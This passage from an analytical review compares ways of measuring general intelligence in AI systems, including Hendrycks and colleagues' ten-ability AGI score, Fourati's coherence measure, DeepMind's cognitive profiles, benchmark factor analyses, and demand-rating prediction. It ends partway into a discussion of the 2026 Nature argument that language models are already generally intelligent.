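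This flexibility makes the total depend on who grades the system. Anyone may assess a system by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders' scores will differ. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, warns that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort the test allows, choices that largely determine the result.

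In the memory tests, for example, the tester must start a new session and disable external tools such as internet search, but the rule doesn't mention notes that a system has written for itself. Hendrycks and colleagues' criticism of document search suggests that they would exclude such notes. A grader who considers the notes part of the system could reasonably disagree, and this choice could change the system's score by up to ten points.

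It is also unclear how a well-educated adult would score. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 stands for mastery of everything the battery tests, not for having a college degree. By definition, about nine out of ten people in the comparison group miss the top mark on the matrix puzzles. Many adults would also fail to recall 90 percent of a list of 10 to 20 words two days after seeing it. If typical graduates scored, hypothetically, 80, GPT-5's score of 57 would be 71 percent of theirs. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), names both this definition and Chollet's work as examples of efforts that lack robust comparisons with people.

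### Where GPT-5's points come from

More than half of GPT-5's points come from the three abilities for which developers have the most training data: knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The next table separates these from the items that come closest to requiring a system to learn something new, which are memory storage (10 points), induction (4) and adaptation (1).

| Part of the battery | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
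|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics | 30 | 18 | 29 |
| Memory storage, induction, adaptation | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Everything else | 55 | 9 | 26 |

The memory items are closer to Chollet's idea of learning than their name suggests. In one, the tester teaches the system an invented cipher and asks it two days later to encrypt a message. In another, the system reads a new 3,000-word story and later has to explain the characters' motives. The tester controls how much experience the system gets, and the system can't rely on prior knowledge.

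The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures adaptation. The system has to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, using only feedback on whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning, and the system has to find the new one. It passes if it makes fewer than 15 errors in total.

So the battery tests more than what a system already knows. But these items carry only 15 of the 100 points, so a system could fail all of them and still score 85. GPT-5 earned 2 of the 15 points, both for induction.

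Hendrycks and colleagues relate the ARC grid puzzles to induction and the ARC-AGI-3 games to adaptation. Induction and adaptation are worth five points together, of which GPT-5 has two. If a later model became perfect at both but otherwise matched GPT-5, its total would rise only from 57 to 60, even though its results on the ARC benchmarks would improve dramatically.

In the rise from 27 to 57, only two of the 30 points came from improvements in the items closest to learning. Ten came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 did not have when Hendrycks and colleagues assessed it, and another 11 came from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics.

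Hendrycks and colleagues give these items so little weight because they weight every ability equally and don't treat reasoning as a stand-in for overall intelligence. In people, tests of fluid ability predict other mental test scores well, which might justify giving them more weight, but Hendrycks and colleagues say this correlation may not hold for AI systems.

This cautious choice limits what we can infer about untested tasks. Without a general factor, high scores on ten abilities are good evidence about a new task only if the task combines those abilities and the system can combine them too. GPT-5's scores give us good reason to expect it to write a decent essay on the Congress of Vienna, which requires knowledge and writing. We should also expect it to struggle to manage a client's account for six months, which requires remembering what the client said months earlier. We couldn't predict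 this difference from the total of 57 alone. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measurement doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate.

### Workarounds, contamination and amnesia

Developers often use a model's strengths to make up for its weaknesses, a practice Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model that can't store new memories will still appear to remember a project if its developers put the project's whole history into every prompt. This is expensive, it can overload the model's attention, and it stops working when a task requires weeks of accumulated context.

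Search tools are another workaround. They reduce the number of facts a model makes up, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they hide two weaknesses. The model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences that it can update.

Whether a tester should allow such workarounds depends on what the tester wants to know. A customer who needs correct answers has little reason to care whether the model searched for them. But the workaround matters to anyone who wants to use these successes to predict that the model will succeed at longer or less familiar tasks. For example, a prompt that has room for two weeks of a project may not have room for two years of it.

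Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a separate problem, contamination, in which companies train models on data very similar or identical to the tests. They say this sometimes happens, and they advise graders to rephrase the questions or substitute similar ones. This should expose memorised answers but not heavy practice on similar problems, and the same limit applies to the grid puzzles. For many of the tasks, the definition lists the datasets and pass marks graders will use, so developers can see them in advance.

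The most important caution is that the total can hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90 with zero for memory storage, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores and not just the sum. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts, but in a sum, ten points gained for speed fully make up for ten points lost for memory.

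### How one zero changes Fourati's measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages in which weak abilities count for more:

$$AGI_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *n* is the number of abilities, and *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub> are their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. A small constant ε, one in a million, replaces any score of zero. The exponent *p* determines how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. When *p* is 0, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. When *p* is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is lower still. A system with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on two abilities would get 0.50, 0.30 and 0.18 under these three means.

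Fourati then averages over the whole range of exponents from −1 to 1:

$$AGI_{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} AGI_p\,dp$$

Including GPT-5's zero for memory storage lowers the geometric mean of its scores from 0.58 to 0.15. The product of the other nine scores is 0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.0073, and its ninth root is 0.58. Multiplying by ε in place of the zero makes the product a million times smaller, and the tenth root of the result is 0.15.

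Fourati reports values for GPT-5 of 58, 50, 16, 0 and 0 percent as *p* falls from 1 to −1 in steps of 0.5. (The calculation starts from a total of 58, not 57.) We can approximate the integral by giving the first and last values half weight to get (29 + 50 + 16 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 24 percent. GPT-4 gets 7 percent.

The next table starts from the published total of 57 and changes only GPT-5's score for memory storage.

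| Memory storage | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.0% | 15% | 23% |
| 1% | 57.1% | 39% | 36% |
| 30% | 60.0% | 54% | 54% |

The ordinary average changes too little when a system gains a basic ability it had lacked. Fourati's measure changes too much, because a memory that works 1 percent of the time is almost useless but raises the result by 13 points. The choice of ε also matters, since raising it from one in a million to one in a thousand would double the geometric mean in the first row to 31 percent.

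The result also depends on how we divide the mind into abilities. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that CHC theory groups storing and retrieving long-term memories under one broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had used this combined ability as one of nine equal abilities, GPT-5 would have scored 20 percent on it and had no zeros. Fourati's measure would then give GPT-5 about 54 percent on the same test results.

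In support of the measure, Fourati notes that 24 percent is much closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which are about 10 or 18 percent, depending on the version. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things. ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles require no lasting memory, so a model without any could in principle solve all of them. But on Fourati's measure, a system with no memory storage can't score above 38 percent, even if it is perfect at everything else.

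That limit is the same whichever ability is missing. If we ignore the few sound-based items in other parts of the battery, a deaf person with full marks for everything except auditory processing would get 90 points in the original sum but only 38 percent on Fourati's measure. The lower figure is clearly too low for a measure of general intelligence, because a person can compensate for not hearing by reading and writing. Forgetting everything at the end of each day is much harder to compensate for. Fourati is right that some missing abilities can't be made up for by others, but the formula treats every missing ability this way.

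### Weighting abilities by what depends on them

Reynolds argues that a slow system can still learn and reason given enough time, but one that can't retain anything can't build on its experience. Reynolds therefore wants to give more weight to abilities that other abilities depend on, and calls equal weighting a strong claim rather than a neutral starting point.

Ideally, researchers would set the weights by weakening one ability at a time and measuring how much the others suffer. They can't do this to people and have not yet done enough of it with machines, so Reynolds proposes provisional weights that combine each ability's loading on the general factor in people with a judgement about what depends on that ability. The example gives 14 percent to reasoning, 13 each to knowledge and mathematics, 12 to working memory, 12 to reading and writing combined, 8 each to vision and hearing, 7 each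 to memory storage and memory retrieval, and 6 to speed.

With these weights, GPT-5's score rises from 57 to 64. The weight of memory storage falls from 10 to 7, even though Reynolds's main example of the problem with equal weights was a system that lacked it. The human loadings probably cause this, because factor analysis misses abilities that nearly everyone has, such as forming lasting memories. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and advises testers to report the equal-weight score too, but the example shows that human correlations can be a poor basis for setting the weights.

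Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. A model might score 70 percent on reasoning today and 30 percent on similar problems in a new session tomorrow. If the model's parameters haven't changed, such a drop would suggest that something in the earlier session was helping it. Hendrycks and colleagues already require a delay and a new session for the memory items, so this objection applies mainly to the other nine abilities.

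To deal with this, Reynolds would retest the whole battery under changed conditions and calculate the correlation between the ten old scores and the ten new ones. The correlation shows whether a system keeps the same strengths and weaknesses. But it would still be perfect if every score fell by half, so testers would also have to report the size of the fall. Reynolds's separate index of durable learning is more useful because its result is reported on its own, so no choice of weights can hide it in a total. To measure durable learning, the tester teaches the system something and checks whether the system retains it in later sessions without outside help.

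### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework avoids the problem of adding up scores by not producing a total. Burnell and colleagues, including Shane Legg, who co-developed the universal measure of intelligence, propose a profile of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, producing outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to use several basic faculties together. Testing these two separately helps predict performance on new tasks from individual abilities, because a system might have every ability a task requires and still fail to combine them.

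This framework treats learning as a separate ability. It includes forming concepts, associating things that occur together, learning from rewards, watching others, practising, and picking up a language. Burnell and colleagues distinguish it from memory by treating a failure to take in a new fact as a failure of learning, and the later loss of a fact already taken in as a failure of memory.

However, the framework still needs good tests of learning. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing benchmarks for learning, attention, social cognition and knowledge of one's own thinking. At the launch, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* a competition on the data-science platform Kaggle to build the tests. The profiles in the original paper are of hypothetical systems, so they don't yet show how any real model compares with GPT-5's 57 points.

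Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed separately from their ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and the network. In the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, speed counts for a tenth of the total, so a company could gain some of those points by buying faster computers.

Testers would use private tasks in a variety of formats, and an independent third party would audit the tasks and the results. The testers would then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, the system's score would be the percentage of these people it outperforms. These scores are easier to interpret than points out of ten, because even someone who has never seen the test can tell that a system at the 30th percentile outperforms 30% of the sample.

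The comparison is fair only if people and machines work under the same conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues disable external tools for many items. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is how people will use it. They admit that this has odd results, as if someone became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They require at least that the people in the comparison get the same tools. This is fairer, but a test of memory for historical events still becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers.

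Percentiles can also make a standard look more modest than it is. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty shows significant cognitive weaknesses. But if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one adult in eleven would be above the median on all ten. The other ten adults would have "significant" weaknesses by this standard, although most of them manage ordinary work and life well. The size of a weakness and the faculty it affects must therefore matter more than whether the score is below the median.

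To know how much a weakness matters, researchers have to compare the profiles of real systems with how well those systems do other work. Burnell and colleagues expect, on theoretical grounds, that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks and one with poor social understanding will struggle with complicated dealings between people, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to show this.

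## Predicting a model's untested scores from a few tested ones

Developers publish scores on many benchmarks whenever they release a model, so researchers have plenty of data to test whether a few scores predict the rest. They can hide one score, predict it from the others, and measure the error. They can also try to predict which questions a model will get right. A total score may help predict which of two models will do better on a new benchmark, but it can't predict which questions either one will get right.

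### How many abilities are behind the scores?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues published the first factor analysis of language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors accounted for 82 percent of the variation. One covered most of the reasoning tasks, another reading comprehension, and the third language modelling, which is predicting the next word of a text.

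Twenty-nine models are a very small sample for explaining the 351 correlations among 27 tasks. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, grouped most of the tasks the same way, so the three factors are probably not just noise.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) studied far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. The final version of their paper, from 2024, starts with 3,862 models from a public website. Many were slight alterations of each other, so they removed near-copies, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation in scores. A weaker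 second factor covered knowledge and reading.

That is a stronger general factor than people have. Human test scores typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation. Part of the difference comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so they can take tests with thousands of questions, and longer tests give less noisy scores. But the average correlation was still 0.63 among the six tests with at most 52 questions. The battery was also narrow, with no spatial tests, and similar tests correlate more strongly than different ones.

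The research organisation Epoch AI ran a similar analysis in 2025 on the data for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which then combined 39 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first sum captured about half the variation, and all the benchmarks listed in it had positive weights of similar size.

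The second dimension, which the author named "Claudiness", was barely distinguishable from noise but had a clear pattern. Models ranked high on it if they were good at using computers and doing office tasks but relatively bad at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The top five were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result | Variation explained |
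|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three related factors | 82% by all three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, plus knowledge and reading | 65.6% by the general factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | One large component, one doubtful | About half by the first |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods. Epoch AI's data also lacked many scores, since few models had been tested on every benchmark. It estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which probably made the scores look more orderly than they are.

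The *ADELE technical blog*, on the website of the computer scientist Lexin Zhou, attributes the disagreement between these studies partly to changes in the models available to researchers. The 2023 study contains direct evidence of this. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). If none of the 29 models had received this training, or all of them had, the two abilities would probably have looked more alike. So the number of factors partly reflects how developers were training models that year.

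### A general factor without a general ability

Scores can rise and fall together even when the abilities behind them have nothing in common. Suppose four companies each sell a package of three programs, one each for mathematics, law and translation. The programs share no code or training data. Each company splits its budget equally among its three programs, but some companies have bigger budgets than others.

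| Company | Budget per program | Mathematics | Law | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 35 | 32 |
| B | 2 | 45 | 48 | 46 |
| C | 4 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| D | 8 | 75 | 74 | 74 |

A factor analysis of these scores would find one factor that explains almost all the variation. We could even predict each translation score exactly by averaging the other two scores and subtracting half a point. The factor measures the size of the budget. The packages have no general ability, because each is only three separate programs.

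Company E now spends 8 on mathematics, 8 on law and only 0.5 on translation. It scores 75 and 74 on the first two tests, so the rule predicts 74 for translation. In the table, each doubling of the budget adds 14 points to the translation score, so a budget of 0.5 gives a score of only 18. The prediction is 56 points too high because E did not divide its money the way the other companies did.

Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for its own general dimension. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming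 and computer use did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence, though such training might also help with other tasks.

Real models lie between these worlds. A single network does all the tasks, and some of what it learns from one subject surely helps with another. But most large models also learn from similar text, go through similar stages of training and improve as developers spend more on computing. A general factor among them reflects both any shared ability and these shared circumstances. It can predict scores well for the next model built in the usual way but badly for a system built differently, such as one trained only on grid puzzles.

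Differences in the models' ages also raise the correlations. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (it gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15). It warns that this figure depends heavily on the range of models. One measure in its data covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart in age will rank in the same order on almost any test.

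A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that among models of the same year, two tests correlate at only 0.3, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that the yearly averages on both tests rise together, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Across all the years combined, the correlation is then (0.3 × 25 + 225)/(25 + 225), or 0.93. Assume scores are normally distributed. If we pick two models at random from all the years, the one that scores higher on the first test will also score higher on the second about 88 percent of the time. For two models from the same year, this falls to about 60 percent, which is the figure someone choosing between this month's models needs.

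Epoch AI has since extended its index to 41 benchmarks. The index had a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks in the correlation analysis, but it includes those benchmarks, so the figure doesn't measure how well the index would predict scores on a benchmark it leaves out. The lowest correlation was 0.46, even though the index includes that benchmark too.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* explicitly includes time in its analysis of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. It also points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A sum such as the AGI score counts how many abilities a system has, but doesn't show whether those abilities are correlated in other systems.

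### Intelligence or achievement?

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability", a neutral term that leaves open whether it is intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Eva Szodorai had earlier defined artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to complete a *novel* standardised task. On that definition, a model that does well because its training covered the subject shows achievement rather than intelligence.

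Factor analysis can't show whether high scores reflect more ability or more opportunity to learn, since both would produce positive correlations. Vocabulary scores in people raise the same problem, but models differ far more in their training than pupils do in their schooling. The models in Ilić and Gignac's sample ranged from roughly 100 million to 238 billion parameters. The number of parameters accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the general factor, and Ilić and Gignac lacked enough information to examine the amount and quality of the training data.

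The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a test for machine intelligence in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts would write a new set of IQ tests for the machine. At the first level, its developers could then supply data and algorithms, much as IBM had prepared Watson for the quiz. At the second level, the machine would have to rely on the data and algorithms it already had. Detterman would accept only success at the second level as intelligence.

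Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may have met the second standard to some extent, because researchers know not to train models on the benchmarks. This seems too generous, because developers had plenty of time to collect similar practice material without copying any questions. The 12 tests came from collections published by 2021, while half of the models were submitted within about five months of March 2024. Ilić and Gignac also say that models often fail to generalise and make mistakes that people would easily avoid.

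A better check would be to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and see whether models' scores on it follow the general dimension. Epoch AI proposes this but sees two difficulties. Nobody outside AI companies knows what was in the training data, so we can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model. Benchmarks that the best models fail also get more attention than ones they succeed on, so the known cases are a biased sample.

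ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 was close to such a benchmark, and it has both problems. Models that led most other tests scored below 1 percent, which nobody could have predicted from a general factor fitted to ordinary benchmarks. But its designers were looking for tasks that machines find hard, and part of the models' failure came from the harness. Predictions from the general dimension can therefore be badly wrong on an unfamiliar kind of task, but we can't tell from this result how often they are.

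### Do tests made for people measure the same thing in models?

A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if it measures the same ability in the same way in both. Psychologists check this before they compare, say, children who speak different languages. They check first that the tests group into the same factors in both groups, then that each test has about the same loading in both, and finally that people with the same ability have the same expected score whichever group they belong to.

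Digit span is an example of how this can fail. A person has to hold nine digits in mind to repeat them, and people who can do this tend to be good at other mental tasks. A language model still has the digits in its prompt when it answers, so it might repeat two hundred of them. If every other model could do the same, the test would not distinguish between them. Even if a model outperformed 99.9 percent of people on digit span, we could not conclude that it has the reasoning ability that usually goes with such a score in a person.

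Ilić and Gignac partly checked the first condition. They sorted their 12 tests into four categories from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. If models' abilities had the same structure as people's, four factors under a general one should have fitted the scores. But the estimated variances of two factors were negative, which is impossible, so they had to abandon the planned factor model.

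The correlations they report suggest why. The tests labelled as fluid reasoning were HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a story, and two sets of arithmetic problems. Each correlated more strongly with some test from another category than with either of the other two fluid-reasoning tests. HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the arithmetic sets.

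Subject names can be a poor guide to which scores correlate, even within mathematics. Ilić and Gignac divided questions from one elementary mathematics test into 51 on reasoning and 41 on mathematical accomplishment. Scores on these two sets correlated at only 0.35, while knowledge of law and ethics correlated at 0.98 with knowledge of health. Random error in the short sets can't fully explain the low correlation, because correcting for their reported reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.87 raises it only to about 0.44.

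This isn't conclusive evidence that human tests lose their structure, because the tests were AI benchmarks that Ilić and Gignac had matched to human categories, and they admit that their measures of fluid reasoning were acceptable at best. Knowledge and reading formed a single factor among the models, and they are also hard to tell apart in people, correlating at 0.91 in a study of 6,701 schoolchildren. A full test of invariance would require giving the same items to many people and many models and comparing the factor loadings.

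The question matters for any score based on human norms, such as the matrix-puzzle percentiles in the 2025 definition of AGI. Without invariance, such a percentile still correctly describes how many puzzles the system solves compared with people, but we can't use it to predict how well the system does on other tasks, as we would for a person. The *ADELE technical blog* makes the related point that AI may need different tests from people, much as children need different tests from adults.

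### Rating the demands of each question

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) start from the questions instead of the correlations between models. They rate each question's demands on 18 scales, then measure how much a model can handle. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how long a question takes and how unlikely it is that the question or something similar has appeared before.

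The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates every question from 0 to 5 or more on each scale, following written descriptions with three examples per level.
2. The researchers give the questions to the model they want to assess. Their battery has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
3. For each scale, they work out what share of questions the model solves at each level. They leave out questions that make a higher demand on any other scale, since the model might fail those for a different reason.
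4. They fit a falling curve to these shares. The level at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success is its ability on that scale, and the 18 abilities make up its *ability profile*.
5. To predict results on new questions, they train a small statistical program on the ratings and on the model's record of successes and failures. The program also takes into account how hard each question is to guess.

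For example, the classic problem of where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Five people rated a sample of questions and then agreed on a common rating for each. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average. So the ratings seem to mean roughly what people would expect, though that alone doesn't make them useful for prediction.

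An ability defined in this way should change less with the choice of questions than an average score does. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and solved 62 percent of the questions used to estimate it. If testers repeated the 699 hardest of these questions 500 times, the model's average score would fall below 40 percent. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each difficulty level would not change.

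The profile also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers test, as Zhou and colleagues emphasise in the supplement to the April 2026 *Nature* version. It uses only one model's results, whereas the results of a factor analysis can change when someone adds ten new models. Zhou and colleagues also say that the two earlier factor analyses give only a qualitative idea of how a model will do on a new task. They also discuss the "observational scaling laws" of Ruan and colleagues, which predict scores for new models, but only total scores on benchmarks already analysed.

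Their simplest example also shows how a total can hide a weakness. A model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5, so the totals suggest success. But the model has only 2 on the second scale, where the question demands 4, so the profile predicts failure and shows that the second ability would have to improve.

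### How well the ratings predict new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 15 models, from small older ones to OpenAI's o1. Their main measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that the method predicted a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen question the model solved than for a randomly chosen one it failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

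They first held out individual questions, so the program had seen the model's results on other questions from the same tasks. They then made the prediction harder by holding out whole tasks, and finally whole benchmarks. They compared their program with two others that used the text of the questions. One was a language model fine-tuned (given extra training) for this purpose, and the other used numerical summaries of the words. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily.

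| Prediction based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summaries of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than the fine-tuned language model at telling successes from failures, but they are better on new benchmarks. We would expect this if the other programs learned features peculiar to certain benchmarks, such as their wording, while the ratings describe something that benchmarks have in common. The predicted chances of success were also close to the actual rates, differing on average by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks.

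A model's average score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on this test, because it gives every question the same chance of being answered correctly. Someone who knows only that a model scored 80 percent cannot tell which fifth of the questions it will get wrong. Average scores were not designed to distinguish between questions, so this test is not a fair way to judge them.

The ratings worked less well for the strongest model, o1, which reasons before answering and solved 84 percent of the battery. The AUROC for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to a shortage of very hard questions. If a model solves most questions even at level 5, there are few failures to show where its limits are. They propose a second set of ratings for questions above that level. Models have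 improved much since o1, so the same 16,108 questions would probably be even less useful for finding the limits of current ones.

Accuracy also depends on how well the training questions cover the possible combinations of demands. Many benchmarks have few of these combinations in common, and only about 300 questions were suitable for measuring the understanding of other minds. A prediction about negotiating a contract would therefore rest on much less evidence than one about a chemistry exam.

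Each program also learned from thousands of a model's answers, so these predictions don't come from a few probes. A smaller battery, which mostly leaves out questions with redundant demands, gave nearly the same profiles. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the 18 scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, which would make the method cheaper to run. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of their scales predicted about as well as all 18, which suggests that success on existing benchmarks depends on fewer separate demands than the scales distinguish.

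Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, reports about 88 percent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks, which sounds like a better result. In the 2025 preprint, however, the AUROC for GPT-4o is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. The summary may have reported AUROC as accuracy, and the two can differ greatly. A prediction that o1 would solve every question in the battery would be right 84 percent of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

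Microsoft's summary also shows why a benchmark's level of demand matters in arguments about whether models can reason. The same model can score above 90 percent on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15 percent on another because the second is more demanding, so an average of the two scores would not describe its performance on either.

### Totals, profiles and ARC scores as predictors

The evidence for totals and the evidence for profiles come mostly from different problems. Epoch AI's correlations suggest that a broad index can reasonably predict which of two models will do better on another ordinary benchmark, at least when one model is much newer. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that demand ratings can reasonably predict which questions a model will solve. The 2025 preprint doesn't test whether profiles are better than an index at ranking models on a new benchmark. Profiles might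 be better if the benchmark relies heavily on one ability, but an index may do just as well if the benchmark mixes many.

It is harder to say how ARC scores compare. Neither of the two factor analyses from 2023 and 2024 included the ARC puzzles. Zhou and colleagues used text questions, and they acknowledge that few of these require interaction or adapting to what happens. One of their scales covers forming concepts, learning and abstraction, but its ratings correlated above 0.8 with some of the other scales, so few questions demand a lot of learning and little else. A model also answers each question separately, with no chance to improve through practice. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a model's efficiency at learning new games predicts anything that its other abilities don't.

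An ARC score would be useful as a predictor only if it added information to the scores people already have. Suppose that across many models, a broad index correlates at 0.8 with a held-out benchmark, and an ARC score correlates with it at 0.7. Alone, the index accounts for 64 percent of the variation in the held-out scores, and the ARC score accounts for 49 percent. If the index and the ARC score correlate with each other at 0.8, using both accounts for only 65 percent. If they correlate at 0.5, using both accounts for 76 percent. The ARC score alone is equally accurate in both cases, but it is worth the extra testing only in the second.

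Researchers could run this comparison with published scores once more models have ARC-AGI-3 results. The held-out tasks should include some that require learning and some that mainly require knowledge, since an ARC score might help predict scores on only one kind. Researchers should also fit their predictions without any of one company's models, then check whether the predictions hold for those models. A harder test would use systems with a different design or training, such as the small networks that learned only grid puzzles.

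## The claim that breadth already shows general intelligence

Some researchers hold that language models can already do so many different things that they must be generally intelligent. Microsoft researchers made an early version of this claim in the 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarises their evidence as GPT-4's ability to solve new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. Aguilera Briones observes that people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

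In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks revived the claim in a *Nature* comment, arguing that current language models already have human-level general intelligence.

### The argument in *Nature*

The four start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Erika Johnson, who reported on the comment for the University of California, explains that they look for breadth, meaning ability in several domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

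1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. We recognise it in people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. We don't require them to be perfect, to master every field or to make revolutionary discoveries.
3. We should judge machines by the same evidence.
4. Current language models provide this evidence, and more of it than we ask of any one person.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

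They sort the evidence for the fourth premise into three levels. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a study at the University of California San Diego in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human in 73 percent of Turing tests, more often than they took the real people for human. The second level is expert performance, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific work. The four say that the best models have reached the first two, and that the third can't be a requirement because few people reach it.

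Breadth is evidence of general intelligence only if it belongs to a single system. If one model converses well and another wins medals, that shows how much the industry can do, not that either model is general.

The bridging assumption is the third premise, which seems to appeal to fairness. Holding people and machines to the same standard is fair, but the same behaviour can be strong evidence in one case and weak evidence in the other, depending on what else we know about where it came from. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this point in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A quick look is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit in a grocery store grew on a tree. It would not be enough if we knew that many people had been working hard to make imitation fruit and that the store might stock some. Maudlin concludes that it isn't a bias to take into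 account that a computer did not grow up or go to school.

GPT-5.6's success in mathematics did not carry over to simple games, although we would expect a person that good at mathematics to manage them. One such failure doesn't refute the claim that the model is generally intelligent, since people have odd weaknesses too. But it does show that we can't assume a machine with an expert's results has the other abilities that experts usually have.

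### Five objections and the replies

The comment answers a series of standard objections. The table gives five of them, from Johnson and the passages quoted on Daily Nous.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
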